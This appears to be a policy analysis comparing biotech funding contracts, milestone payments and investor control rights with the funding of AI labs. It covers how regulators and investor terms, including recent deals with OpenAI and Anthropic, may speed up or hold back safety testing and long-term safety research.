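| Da Rin and colleagues | Managers at large companies | Bonuses for progress | Success of in-house drugs |
| Hermosilla | Large companies | A failed Phase III trial | Success of licensed drugs |
| Adda and colleagues | Companies of all sizes | Approval depends on results | Share of favourable results |
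| Carpenter and colleagues | US regulators | Official review targets | Later warnings and withdrawals |
| Cohen and colleagues | Regulators in several countries | Year-ends, month-ends and holidays | Reported adverse effects |

None of them looked separately at young companies without revenue, and none measured what a company spent on safety.

### Why hurried companies still did their safety tests

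The company studies deal with wasted effort partly because failed projects are easy to count and injuries are hard to trace to a manager's bonus. Another reason is that a drug company in a hurry has few legal ways to save time on safety, since it cannot move forward until outsiders have reviewed its safety evidence.

The first check comes before any person takes the drug. The company asks the regulator for permission to start trials and submits its laboratory and animal data. In the United States, the trial may begin after 30 days unless the FDA objects. According to Conter and Ion's *Financing Innovation with Correlated Projects*, the company must then submit detailed reports in each phase, and regulators can halt development if a drug looks unsafe.

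The FDA does this through a clinical hold, an order that prevents a trial from starting or continuing. Under US regulations, it can impose a hold if participants would face an unreasonable risk, or if the company has not provided enough information to judge the risk. A company that is short of time therefore does not reach the next phase sooner by leaving out a safety test, because the FDA can stop the trial over the missing information. The FDA must explain a hold in writing, and the company can resume once it has resolved the problem to the agency's satisfaction.

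An ethics committee must also approve the trial plan and the information participants receive before they consent. In the United States, the committee has at least five members, including one who is not a scientist and one with no other connection to the institution. It can demand changes, refuse approval, or withdraw approval if participants suffer unexpected serious harm.

Large trials usually also have a data monitoring board, a group of independent doctors and statisticians who can see, during the trial, which patients received the drug and how they are doing. The company's own team normally cannot see this. The board may recommend stopping because the drug is causing harm, has clearly worked, or has no realistic chance of working. US regulations require a board only for certain emergency research, and its advice does not formally bind the company. A company that ignored a warning about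 harm would still have to answer to the ethics committee and the FDA.

These checks have weaknesses because companies pay the members of monitoring boards and the fees of many ethics committees, and supply most of the data that regulators see. Wasted effort can also harm patients. Those in a Phase II trial take some risk, and they have very little to gain if the team already doubts that the drug works. Adda and colleagues likewise write that volunteers should not take part in further trials of a drug that is highly unlikely to help.

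Even so, the checks change what a milestone does. The illustrative AI lab could avoid a cost of $940m by skipping three months of safety work. A drug company whose tranche depends on starting Phase II cannot save money this way, because it needs the safety results to start. Its investors know this when they choose the date, so they have reason to leave time for the tests. The company still controls other decisions, such as whether a drug is promising enough to justify a trial, and Da Rin and colleagues found the damage in that decision.

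The law also limits what a drug company can do when its money runs out. Conter and Ion drew on a database of about 400,000 trials and found that lack of funding accounted for 2.2% of terminated trials in 2000 and 7.8% in 2023. Terminations for this reason were more likely when investors were pessimistic or few companies were listing on the stock market. The figures include university trials, so they do not measure company failures alone. When cash runs short, the trial usually stops and the drug stays off the market, so patients may lose a useful treatment.

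### What binds an AI lab in December 2026

No law in the United States or the European Union requires a lab to get permission before it trains a model. The rules in force mostly cover what a developer must publish, test or report, and several do not apply to a lab without sales.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its strictest duties apply only to those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500m of revenue in the previous year. These large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and send California regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. They can face a penalty of up to $1m per violation.

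A lab without revenue is exempt from these requirements, however much it spends on computing. It must still publish basic information when it releases a model above the computing threshold and report serious safety incidents to the state, and it must not punish employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. The revenue threshold spares small companies paperwork, but it also exempts a lab that has raised billions of dollars but has no revenue.

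The EU's AI Act has no revenue threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties apply to models that a developer places on the European market, and offering a free download can count as doing so. A lab like Safe Superintelligence, which has released nothing, can therefore do years of research before most of these duties affect it.

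The developer does the testing itself and doesn't wait for approval. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. For a lab with no turnover, the limit is €15m, roughly three days of the illustrative lab's burn. A fine of that size would not persuade a lab to accept a $940m delay. The Commission can also demand that a developer restrict or withdraw a model, which a lab counting on revenue from the release would take more seriously.

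The US federal government has gone further in practice than its rules suggest. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it imposes no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

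Like a clinical hold, this lets officials keep a product from its users. But a drug company can read the grounds for a hold in the regulations beforehand and plan its tests accordingly. An order that states it is not a licensing system gives a lab no licensing standard to prepare for and its investors no way to judge how much time a milestone should allow. At the illustrative lab's rate of spending, an interruption as long as Anthropic's would cost about $114m.

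Congress may create something closer to drug regulation. According to Transformer's *The Strongest AI Bills Yet* (2026), there were three major proposals by 4 December. None is law, but each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
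- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, would set no binding federal safety standards in its revised form.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm others. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Schiff's bill comes closest to the approval process for a new drug. It would make it much harder for a lab to save time by skipping the required tests before releasing a model, but the lab would have to pay its bills during the review. If a review took ten months, the FDA's target for ordinary drugs, the illustrative lab would spend $1.8bn waiting, unless it could use the time for other work. Investors in drug companies expect such a wait and budget for it.

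Requiring approval before release would also involve regulators later than drug law does. The FDA becomes involved before the first volunteer takes a drug, while a lab could train a dangerous model and use it internally for months before applying to release it. Evaluators inside the company, as in the SAFE AI Act, could examine the model during that time.

### How far the drug evidence carries over

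The findings about weak projects probably apply to AI labs. Da Rin and colleagues found damage where managers were rewarded for progress, knew more than the people checking them, and worked in a field where failure was common enough to excuse. A lab with a capability milestone and no released product meets the first two conditions, and investors expect many new AI labs to fail. AI research also has no equivalent of Phase III, the large standard trials that expose weak projects before they reach customers.

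The size of the effect at an AI lab is harder to predict. The managers in that study could lose part of a bonus, while the illustrative lab could lose a $5bn tranche, which should make its managers respond more strongly. But founders own much of their company and could lose that stake in a scandal, which should make them more careful than an employee with an annual target.

The drug studies give much less guidance on whether a lab would cut its safety work. They can't show what companies do when safety testing is optional, because the law seldom let companies choose. The company studies report little harm to patients, but that may be because of the checks rather than the companies' restraint, so it isn't a reason for comfort. Nor do the studies prove that labs will cut corners. The closest evidence is indirect. The smaller companies' results looked better than selection could explain, and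 Adda and colleagues consider enforcement in that area too weak.

The research on regulators is relevant whenever an outsider examines a lab's models. An independent examiner has less reason than the founders to want a model to pass, but the FDA's reviewers were independent too, and they still approved drugs in a rush before their deadlines. It is disputed whether the official deadlines harmed patients, but the rush itself is clear. A government team with 30 days to examine a model, or a testing company whose report is due the week before a funding tranche, would face the same temptation to finish on time.

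Cohen and colleagues propose that regulators review drugs they approved in a busy period again before those drugs go on sale. An investor could similarly postpone the milestone by one day for each extra day the examiner needs. A month of further tests would then cost the illustrative lab its usual burn of $180m without putting the $5bn at risk.

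## How control rights shift to investors in biotechnology

Investors who set a milestone often want a say in how the company reaches it. They get it through control rights, or powers over the company's decisions. Biotechnology companies grant these rights in two kinds of contract. In a venture capital deal, a fund buys shares in the company as a whole. In an alliance, a larger company, usually a drug maker, pays a small one to do particular research projects and receives rights to the results.

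These rights matter for safety because somebody has to approve a safety team's budget and agree to each delay. If that person answers to an investor, the founders' commitment to safety may not be enough.

### The rights and what each one allows

| Right | What its holder can do | Possible effect on an AI lab's safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Board seat | See internal reports; vote on budgets, large contracts and the choice of chief executive | The investor learns of dangers early and votes on delays |
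| Board majority | Decide those questions alone | The investor can overrule founders, whether they want to wait or to rush |
| Veto over the budget | Block spending outside the agreed plan | Unplanned tests need the investor's consent |
| Veto over new shares | Block a funding round or a new shareholder | The lab needs consent to bring in a more patient investor |
| Replacement of managers | Dismiss the chief executive, usually through the board | Managers who resist a deadline risk their jobs |
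| Places on a research committee | Help choose projects, or block them | The partner can favour research that makes models more capable |
| Right to shelve a project | Stop work that the company wants to continue | Slow safety research can end early |
| Rights over publications | Delay or prevent them | Safety findings may stay secret |
| Rights over results | Own patents; make, license or sell the product | The partner can influence when a model goes on sale |

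Lerner and Merges (1998), in *The Control of Technology Alliances*, examined 25 rights in 200 biotechnology alliances from 1980 to 1995. The most common was the right to shelve projects. For each of the other 24 rights, in at least 86% of the cases where the paying company held that right, it could also shelve projects. A partner can often end the whole contract too. Lerner and Malmendier found this right more often where the parties could not specify the research in advance.

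Venture investors get more power over the company than alliance partners do, but less over the research. Nearly every venture deal that Kaplan and Stromberg studied guaranteed the investor a board seat, and many gave investors a majority. *Financial Contracting in Biotech Strategic Alliances* (Robinson and Stuart, 2002) examines 126 contracts for early genetic research. Fewer than a fifth of the deals with unlisted companies gave the partner a board seat, and none gave it a majority. The partner usually filled half the seats on the committee that ran the project. Some committees decided by majority and others unanimously, but with equal numbers either side could block a decision. Sixteen contracts named individual scientists who had to work on the project.

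A venture investor usually gives up control as the company matures, but an alliance partner has reason to keep control throughout because it needs the results for its own products. The small company can still limit its partner's control. When Bayer bought about $96m of shares in Millennium Pharmaceuticals in 1998, it could send a representative to board meetings twice a year but could not increase its stake for three years. But Millennium needed Bayer's approval before it published information about any drug candidate Bayer was developing.

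Investors' power to dismiss managers can also make the managers' reports less reliable. Laux (2026) models founders who can manipulate the results investors use to decide whether to replace them. In the model, when performance is hard to measure, founders manipulate results more, investors replace them less often, and founders who leave receive smaller payments. Managers at an AI lab without a product would therefore have another reason to keep quiet about a safety problem.

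### Who decides what the contract leaves open

A research contract cannot list every decision in advance, because nobody knows what the research will find. Economists call such contracts incomplete. The parties therefore have to agree on who will decide what the contract leaves open.

In 1992 the economists Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton modelled how a founder with an idea but no money should share control with an investor. The investor cares only about profit, while the founder also cares about things such as reputation or keeping a favourite project alive. As Robinson and Stuart summarise the result, the founder should own the project if these personal benefits rise and fall with its total value. When the two interests conflict, it can be better for the founder to decide while things go well and for the investor to take over after bad news. But the investor has to expect a return, so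 if founder control would not provide one, the investor must get more control, even where the founder's decisions would be worth more to the two of them together.

A founder's commitment to safety can be one of these personal benefits. A founder may want to hold back an AI model even though this brings in no profit, and an investor in control would have no financial reason to agree. But if the founder most wants to be the first to build a powerful system, an investor who worries about lawsuits may be more careful than the founder.

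In *The Management of Innovation*, Aghion and Tirole (1994) used the same approach to ask who should own an invention when one party does the research and another pays for it. An example with invented figures shows why a shortage of cash can leave the wrong party owning the invention.

Suppose that a successful result is worth $1bn. If the small company owns it, the financier has to bargain for it and each side ends up with half. If the financier owns it, the financier keeps everything. The researchers work harder when they own the result, so the chance of success is 60% instead of 40%. Leaving research costs aside, the expected values are:

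| Owner of the result | Small company | Financier | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small company | $300m | $300m | $600m |
| Financier | $0 | $400m | $400m |

The two sides together are $200m better off if the small company owns the result, but the financier is $100m worse off. A small company with cash could pay the financier $100m or slightly more at the start, keep ownership and still be better off. A company without cash cannot make that payment. It could promise the financier a larger share of the later profit, but its researchers would then have less to gain from the hard work that creates the extra value.

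According to Lerner and Merges, the theory therefore predicts that control will go where it produces the most value only if the research company has enough money. Even then, that value excludes harm to anyone outside the deal, so an arrangement that suits both parties may still include too little safety work.

### How much control a company gives up when cash is short

The drug delivery company ALZA is an extreme case. In January 1978 it was spending $2m a month more than it received and had little more than $1m in the bank, enough to last about two weeks. It had almost used up its credit line, had broken several loan conditions and could not sell shares to the public.

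The Swiss drug company Ciba-Geigy rescued ALZA and took almost complete control. It received eight of the eleven seats on ALZA's board, a large majority on the body that approved research projects, and the right to make any ALZA product, including future ones. It could also block alliances with other companies. Its preferred shares carried 80% of the votes, although they would convert into only 53% of the equity.

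Ciba-Geigy's formal control did not enable it to direct ALZA's research. ALZA's scientists went around Ciba-Geigy's middle managers or ignored their instructions, and the two companies ended the alliance in November 1981. Ciba-Geigy did have good reason to want control, because ALZA's leaders had directed research poorly throughout the 1970s.

ImmuLogic, which was developing allergy drugs, avoided ALZA's position. In 1991 its managers feared that a large partner would drag out negotiations until the company was nearly out of money and then demand concessions. So they listed the company on the stock market in May, before announcing an alliance with Marion Merrell Dow in December. ImmuLogic kept many rights, including an equal role in planning US marketing.

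Repligen, with $33m in cash, could divide control with the drug company Eli Lilly largely by expertise. Repligen directed the development of the main drug and would manufacture it, while Lilly controlled marketing. Repligen accepted a lower royalty in exchange for manufacturing, so the two sides could negotiate a price for control. This division is consistent with the survey in *Explaining Preferences for Control Rights in Strategic Alliances* (Haeussler and Higgins, 2012), in which the abilities that biotechnology companies had or hoped to acquire helped explain which rights they wanted.

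The 200 alliances show the same pattern as these cases, though less dramatically. In one of Lerner and Merges's supplementary analyses, the partner held about one fewer of the 25 rights for each extra $100m of shareholders' equity in the small company. The result held after they controlled for the year of the alliance and removed rights that tended to appear together. But their supplementary models explain at most a tenth of the variation in the number of rights across alliances, so a company's finances were only one of many influences.

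Two results fit the theory badly. Partners tended to receive more rights when projects were at an early stage, where the small company's knowledge should matter most, although this relationship was less clear in fuller analyses. Among companies with little money, those with more relevant patents gave up more control, whereas patents helped richer companies keep it. Lerner and Merges take this as a reason to doubt that alliances maximise the two companies' joint value. Partners seem instead to have taken whatever rights they could get, and companies with good patents but little money had more to take.

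An AI lab that runs low on cash would probably have less time to bargain than its finances suggest. If negotiations took as long as they do for a normal drug licensing deal, the illustrative lab would use up its last 4.2 months of cash before the talks ended, and its bargaining position would be close to ALZA's. Founders who want to keep control of safety decisions would do better to negotiate for it while they can still turn an investor down.

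### Alliances from years when money was scarce

If companies give up control only because they are short of cash, their alliances should do worse than others. Lerner, Shane and Tsai (2003) tested this in *Do equity financing cycles matter?* by comparing 200 alliances from 1980 to 1995 under different stock market conditions. Biotechnology companies' ability to sell new shares rises and falls for reasons largely unrelated to any one company's research. When they could sell very few, small companies relied more on alliances and were more likely to give most of the control to the larger partner.

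Alliances from periods when money was scarce were significantly less successful and less likely to lead to an FDA-approved drug, according to The Business of Biotechnology's *Biotech-Pharma Alliances*, an excerpt from a book by Drakeman, Drakeman and Oraiopoulos. An earlier version of the study, *Do Equity Financing Cycles Matter?* (Lerner and Tsai, 2000), tied the poor results to agreements that combined scarce money with control by the large partner, rather than to scarce money alone, which might have led companies to cut corners or sell weaker projects.

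The companies were also unusually likely to renegotiate these agreements if the market recovered, which supports the theory. A small company that can raise money elsewhere is in a stronger position to ask for its rights back, and a partner may agree if that would help the research. But the renegotiations could also reflect only a change in bargaining power, with no gain for the research.

Alspaugh found in a 2011 MIT thesis, *The effects of licensing and equity financing cycles on pharmaceutical development*, that drugs small companies licensed when share sales were lowest moved from Phase II to Phase III more often than others. This seems to point the other way. One explanation is that companies with other sources of money keep their best drugs and license the rest. Another is that large companies can pick the best drugs when sellers have no other source of money.

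Both findings can be true. Alspaugh measured progress to the next phase, not approval, and did not compare drugs by who controlled them. Da Rin and colleagues' results on bonuses also show that large companies may push a weak drug into the next phase. Still, the thesis is a warning that the drugs themselves differ between good and bad years, and no study of market cycles can fully remove that difference.

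If the finding does apply to AI, a fall in investors' enthusiasm would leave labs with less time before their money ran out. Labs that had kept control during the boom would also start to sell it to investors, and the terms could outlast the funding shortage unless the lab recovered enough to renegotiate them.

### When involved investors hold research back

Acerta Pharma shows how control rights can change the direction of research. In 2014 the company was testing acalabrutinib, a blood cancer drug, but could not afford to pursue every use for it. The founding chief executive wanted to test it against the most common form of adult leukaemia. A rival drug already treated that disease, so Acerta would have had to compare the two directly and follow patients for years. The lead investor, a small fund that specialised in blood cancers, preferred to test the drug against a rare lymphoma, for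 which it qualified for faster approval.

The chief executive lost the job over the disagreement. Acerta followed the investor's plan, and AstraZeneca bought the company in 2015. The FDA approved the drug for the lymphoma in 2017, but first-year sales were below $100m. In 2019 the drug was approved for the leukaemia after a successful comparison with its rival, and by 2023 annual sales had reached $2.5bn. According to the researchers' summary in ProMarket, the investor had also backed the rival drug, so it had reason to avoid comparing the two.

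*How Does VC Activism Backfire in Startup Experimentation?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) looked for the same behaviour in American drug start-ups between 2000 and 2020. It tracked each project, defined as one drug for one use, every quarter until the company went public, giving 84,846 observations. In an average quarter, 1.3% of projects moved to the next phase.

Nobody can directly observe how much an investor interferes, so the researchers used two indirect measures. The first was the number of start-ups each investor had backed in the previous ten years. The second was an index of how unevenly the investor had divided its money among drug companies, with a value of one if everything went into a single company. Investors with few companies have more time for each, and they did join their companies' boards more often.

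Projects moved more slowly when their investors were more focused. A difference of one standard deviation in portfolio size changed the quarterly chance of progress by 0.58 percentage points, or 44% of the average. By this measure, the effect was about three times as strong for diseases with long development times, usually more than eight years, as for diseases with shorter ones. The effect was also statistically significant in the laboratory stage and Phase I but not in later trials. This difference between early and later stages is less convincing, because the estimated effect of portfolio size was the same in both groups and there were six times as many observations of early projects.

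The investors' own deadline may be the reason. A venture fund usually has to return money to its own investors within about ten years. If a project has no convincing results by then, the fund must sell its shares to buyers who cannot judge the research and therefore pay less, so it does better with a project that produces a visible result sooner. Li and colleagues also found that focused investors tended to keep each start-up in its main disease area, which reduced competition between companies they owned.

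The reasons companies gave for ending projects are consistent with this. Companies with more focused investors ended more projects to give priority to others, but did not end more for lack of money or because the drug did not work. This evidence is thin, because the calculation covered only 194 projects, and about 15% of them, or roughly 29, ended for reasons of priority.

### Did the investors cause the delay?

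Focused investors might have had weaker projects. Li and colleagues therefore looked for an instrument, an outside event that made some investors more focused without affecting the drugs. Between 2013 and 2020, sixteen US states added sustainability goals to the investment policies of their public pension funds. Venture funds backed by these pension funds then invested in fewer energy companies and held narrower portfolios, which should have left them more time for the drug companies they had already invested in.

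Li and colleagues found that drug projects slowed when more of their investors were exposed to the new policies. They counted only investors that had backed a company before the change, so new pairings of investors and companies could not explain the result.

The method works only if the policies affected drug research solely through investors' attention. Drug companies are neither especially clean nor especially polluting, which makes this more plausible. The affected funds' spending on healthcare rose by about 8%, which was not statistically significant, and extra money should have sped projects up. But a pension fund's new policy might also change which medical research a fund prefers or how much reporting it demands.

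The size of the estimates is a more serious problem. With the instrument, the effect of portfolio size is seven times as large as in the simple comparison. By this estimate, a typical reduction in portfolio size would cut the quarterly chance of progress by four percentage points, which is impossible when the average chance is 1.3%. The direction of the result is therefore more believable than its size. The exposed investors' portfolios were also about half as large as they would otherwise have been, yet these investors cut the number of energy investments by only about 2%, so much of the narrowing must have come from somewhere else.

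Li and colleagues suggest that the affected investors were generalists who shifted their attention from energy to drug companies without knowing much about drugs. If so, the instrument measures the harm from inexpert supervision and provides weaker evidence about supervision by specialists who understand the research.

A separate test used new direct flights between investors and the companies they had backed. Early projects slowed down after a lead investor gained a direct flight, while the effect on later projects was mixed. Two quite different methods gave the same result for early research, so that finding deserves some weight.

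### Where investor oversight helps

The idea of using flights came from Bernstein, Giroud and Townsend, who found in 2016 that closer monitoring led companies to obtain more patents. Only 5.6% of the companies in their sample were in the life sciences, so their result and the one for early drug research can both be true. Li and colleagues also cite research that found venture investors help young companies recruit, raise money and manage themselves more professionally.

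Investor focus has benefits in drug development too. The researchers report in ProMarket that start-ups with specialist investors had more mature projects when they listed on the stock market, and that their shares were discounted nearly 11% less than those of companies with generalist investors. But only 2.8% of the start-ups with the most focused investors listed, compared with about 23% of those whose investors had the largest portfolios.

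That comparison may understate how well focused investors do, because it counts only stock market listings and would leave out acquisitions such as AstraZeneca's purchase of Acerta. Slower progress can also be a good sign if the cause is an investor refusing to pay for a weak trial. A well-informed investor with the right to shelve a project could have stopped the managers who advanced weak drugs for a bonus.

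The same right could make an AI lab safer. A board member who reads the test results and has seen other companies fail might insist on another month of testing when the founders want to release. But investors would be careful for this reason only to the extent that an accident would cost them money, and their funds may sell the shares before one happens.

### Is long-term safety research like the projects investors dropped?

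Investor pressure can delay work as well as hurry it. Acerta's investor hurried one project and held back another. An AI lab under similar pressure might test its next model properly but quietly end research that will matter in five years.

Some safety research resembles the slow drug projects. Work on how models reach their answers, or on how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves, may take years and may fail. Even if it succeeds, an outside buyer may find it hard to recognise the success. Testing a finished model, by contrast, is quick, concerns a product about to go on sale and produces a report that an investor can show to customers. An involved investor might well support the testing and drop the research.

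Long-term safety research is in some ways more at risk of being shelved than the drug projects were. A drug that investors shelved could have earned billions, as Acerta's did. Much safety research will never become a product, and part of its benefit goes to the public and to other labs. An investor that owns shares in many labs, as Nvidia does, could recover some of that benefit if one lab shares a useful method with the rest. But the investor could also decide that two labs working on the same safety problem are wasting its money, as focused drug investors did when they avoided overlapping projects.

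Saving cash would be a poor reason to cut long-term safety research. If half of the illustrative lab's safety spending went to research with no results due for several years, ending it would save at most $9m a month and add about 1.2 months of runway. But the drug investors did not seem to drop projects for lack of money either. They wanted the company to concentrate on something else, and an AI lab's investors could want to move the safety researchers and their chips to the next model.

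The law required drug companies to run safety tests but not to continue slow projects, so investors held back research that the law left optional. Most safety work at an AI lab is also optional. Long-term research is the part whose loss is least likely to be noticed at first, because ending it doesn't delay a release or cause a missed deadline. The loss may become visible only when the lab has a model it doesn't know how to control.

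## What investors and computing suppliers have obtained from AI labs

Contracts between AI labs and their investors are usually private. Most of the exceptions exist because US securities law requires listed companies, such as Amazon, and labs preparing to sell shares to the public to disclose their most important agreements. Company announcements and press reports provide some of the missing information, but less reliably.

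The best-documented deals involve OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which have large revenues. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8bn. The deals therefore show what investors ask for when they attach conditions to an AI investment, but not how a lab without sales would behave under the same conditions.

In four of these deals, a large part of the money depended on a later event.

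| Deal | Sum without the condition | Conditional sum | Published condition | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank and OpenAI, 2025 | $20bn | $20bn | OpenAI's restructuring by the end of 2025 | Company statement |
| Amazon and OpenAI, February 2026 | $15bn | $35bn | A stock market listing or a blacked-out milestone | Filed contract |
| Google and Anthropic, April 2026 | $10bn | $30bn | Revenue targets, with the figures blacked out | Company statement and filed contract |
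| Amazon and Anthropic, April 2026 | $5bn | Up to $20bn | Commercial milestones, some of them for computing capacity | Company statement and filed contract |

### Amazon's $50bn for OpenAI

Amazon agreed to the OpenAI investment on 27 February 2026. According to Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), the first $15bn was due on 31 March. Amazon had to pay the other $35bn when OpenAI either listed in the United States or met "specified milestones", whichever came first. The commitment would lapse at the end of 2028.

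Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), the contract for the $35bn, is public, but the definition of the milestone is blacked out. Amazon would have had five business days to pay after OpenAI gave notice that it had reached the milestone. Before the companies signed, The Information reported that the money could depend on OpenAI reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human abilities. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then told CNBC that the company was not making new deals that stop at AGI, according to GeekWire. His remark does not rule out an AGI milestone, because a deal could pay out at AGI and still continue afterwards.

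Amazon could also buy any of the shares early, at the price of about $688 each fixed in February. If OpenAI's shares doubled in value, Amazon could still buy $70bn worth of them for $35bn. If they fell, it could wait, and would have to buy only if OpenAI listed or reached the milestone.

Several events would have released Amazon from paying, including OpenAI's insolvency or an agreement to sell the company. Amazon's commitment would also have ended if the companies' separate collaboration agreement had ended. Under that agreement, which the companies have not published, OpenAI supplies models to Amazon and its cloud customers. If it sets delivery dates for models, a safety delay could have breached it and put the $35bn at risk, even with nearly three years left to reach the milestone.

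Amazon paid the full $50bn within about five months. It disclosed this in its quarterly report of 31 July, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* and 钛媒体's *亚马逊完成对OpenAI总计500亿美元全额投资*. After the first $15bn, it paid $13.7bn in the second quarter and the last $21.3bn after 30 June. OpenAI had not gone public, and Amazon did not explain why it had paid.

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had not met the other condition either, according to 张 in *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*. Microsoft had almost exclusive control over OpenAI's cloud services and had considered legal action over the Amazon deal. Amazon agreed to pay in full only after OpenAI renegotiated its contract with Microsoft in April. If this account is correct, Amazon used its right to buy early, and being able to sell cloud services to OpenAI mattered more to the timing than any milestone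 did.

### Google's and Amazon's terms with Anthropic

Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Google would invest $10bn in cash immediately and another $30bn if Anthropic met performance targets, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026). The first payment valued Anthropic at $350bn. The contracts became public on 26 October, when Anthropic filed to list its shares. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie the $30bn to revenue targets, but the targets are blacked out.

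US rules let companies omit from their filings any terms they treat as confidential and not material. Because the filings are for investors, a company could judge a term immaterial even if it put pressure on the safety team.

A revenue target makes a safety delay more expensive, because a lab that holds back a model also holds back sales that would count towards the target. This pressure is probably mild for Anthropic. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had $131bn on hand, so Google's $30bn would equal about 23% of its cash. By contrast, the illustrative lab's second tranche was more than six times the cash it had left when the payment was due.

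Amazon invested $8bn in Anthropic between 2023 and 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. In April 2026 it promised up to $25bn more, with $5bn payable immediately. 张 reports that Amazon had paid $18bn of the combined $33bn by the end of July, so $10bn of the new money had arrived.

Amazon has also agreed to lend to Anthropic through a credit facility, with more of the loan becoming available as Amazon delivers computing capacity. Because Amazon, not Anthropic, has to meet the milestones, a safety delay at Anthropic would not in itself hold up the loan. But with each delivery Anthropic has more chips to pay for and can borrow more, which gives it a reason to use the chips profitably soon.

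### SoftBank and OpenAI's restructuring

SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, agreed in 2025 to lead an investment of up to $40bn in OpenAI. It said the total could fall to $20bn if OpenAI did not complete a planned restructuring by the end of the year. OpenAI had begun as a non-profit, and its for-profit arm capped what investors could earn. The restructuring would give investors ordinary shares instead.

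OpenAI completed the change in October 2025, leaving a non-profit foundation in control of a new public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profit. SoftBank paid the rest in December.

This condition concerned OpenAI's legal form, which affects who can decide to delay a model and whose interests they must consider. OpenAI had to negotiate the change with Microsoft and the attorneys general of California and Delaware while $20bn depended on meeting the deadline. A lab without sales would find it harder to let such a deadline pass, even if its board wanted more time to decide how the new company would protect safety.

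### What the milestones reward

None of the published conditions in the four deals mentions safety. They concern a stock market listing, revenue, computing capacity and OpenAI's legal form. The blacked-out passages in the OpenAI contract could contain a safety condition, but press reports suggest the condition is a technical breakthrough. Amazon could also have waived any condition on its payment, and nobody outside the deal has a right to enforce the contract.

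If the hidden milestone was AGI, OpenAI stood to receive $35bn for building a system that would need especially careful testing. The two companies might then have disputed whether a model was as capable as a person, and they could have settled the dispute without anyone examining whether the model was safe.

The deadlines were less strict than the illustrative lab's. OpenAI had 34 months to reach its milestone, and going public would also have released the money. For most of that period, three months of extra testing would have put little at risk, but SoftBank's condition gave OpenAI only about nine months.

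### Influence through cloud contracts

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition regulator, used its legal powers to obtain internal documents about three partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. Its staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), describes what the cloud companies received. The report covers information the companies provided up to September 2024, and the staff removed many details to protect confidential business information.

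At least one partnership let a cloud company's executives advise the lab, and at least one entitled the cloud company to advance notice of important decisions. The companies used these rights to differing degrees. Microsoft also had an observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024 and kept receiving information after giving up the seat. If a delayed release counts as an important decision, advance notice would let a partner argue against the delay before the lab announces it.

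Some contracts also restricted how the labs sold their models. In at least one partnership, the lab could not release a new model through its own service before launching it on the partner's cloud. A cautious lab might want to try a model on some of its own customers first, to find problems while few people were using it. It might need its partner's consent to do that under a term like this.

The cloud companies also required the labs to spend much of the invested money on their services, which FTC staff call "circular spending". Google had invested $2.55bn in Anthropic, which had committed to spend at least $3bn on Google's cloud. Amazon's first $4bn came with a commitment from Anthropic to spend at least $4bn on Amazon's cloud. One cloud company wrote in an internal document that if the lab ran out of money, it could resell the computing capacity or use it itself, so it risked less than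 the size of its investment suggests.

The sums are now much larger. When Amazon invested its $50bn, OpenAI expanded an existing $38bn cloud contract with Amazon by $100bn over eight years, GeekWire reports. That is $2 of new spending for every $1 Amazon invested. OpenAI also agreed to use enough of Amazon's Trainium chips to draw two gigawatts of power.

A lab can buy back some freedom to choose its computing suppliers. In October 2025, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, and OpenAI committed to buy another $250bn of Microsoft's cloud services. Repligen had accepted a lower royalty in return for control over manufacturing, whereas OpenAI took on a larger bill to cover from future sales.

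The partnerships also gave cloud companies access to the labs' technology, including model specifications and development methods. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in 2023 that Microsoft could continue the work itself if OpenAI disappeared. If a partner has such rights, a lab that stops developing a model for safety reasons cannot be sure that the work will stop.

The FTC staff studied competition rather than safety and did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2025) records that two of the agency's commissioners disagreed with part of the report. The published text shows no right to shelve a lab's research, which was the most common right in the biotechnology alliances that Lerner and Merges studied, but some details about what a partner could influence are blacked out, so such a right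 may exist.

### Founders with the votes

Amazon and Google provided billions of dollars to Anthropic without obtaining ordinary voting rights. Under the share structure in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), business partners mainly hold Class N shares, which normally have no votes. These shares generally gain votes if a partner sells them to an unrelated buyer. Amazon's stake is also capped at 12%, according to Rijo.

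Once Anthropic goes public, a company owned by its seven co-founders will hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created to help balance profit against its public purpose, generally elects and removes a majority of the board. The trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic. Neither the founders' share nor the trust's shares entitle their holders to any profit.

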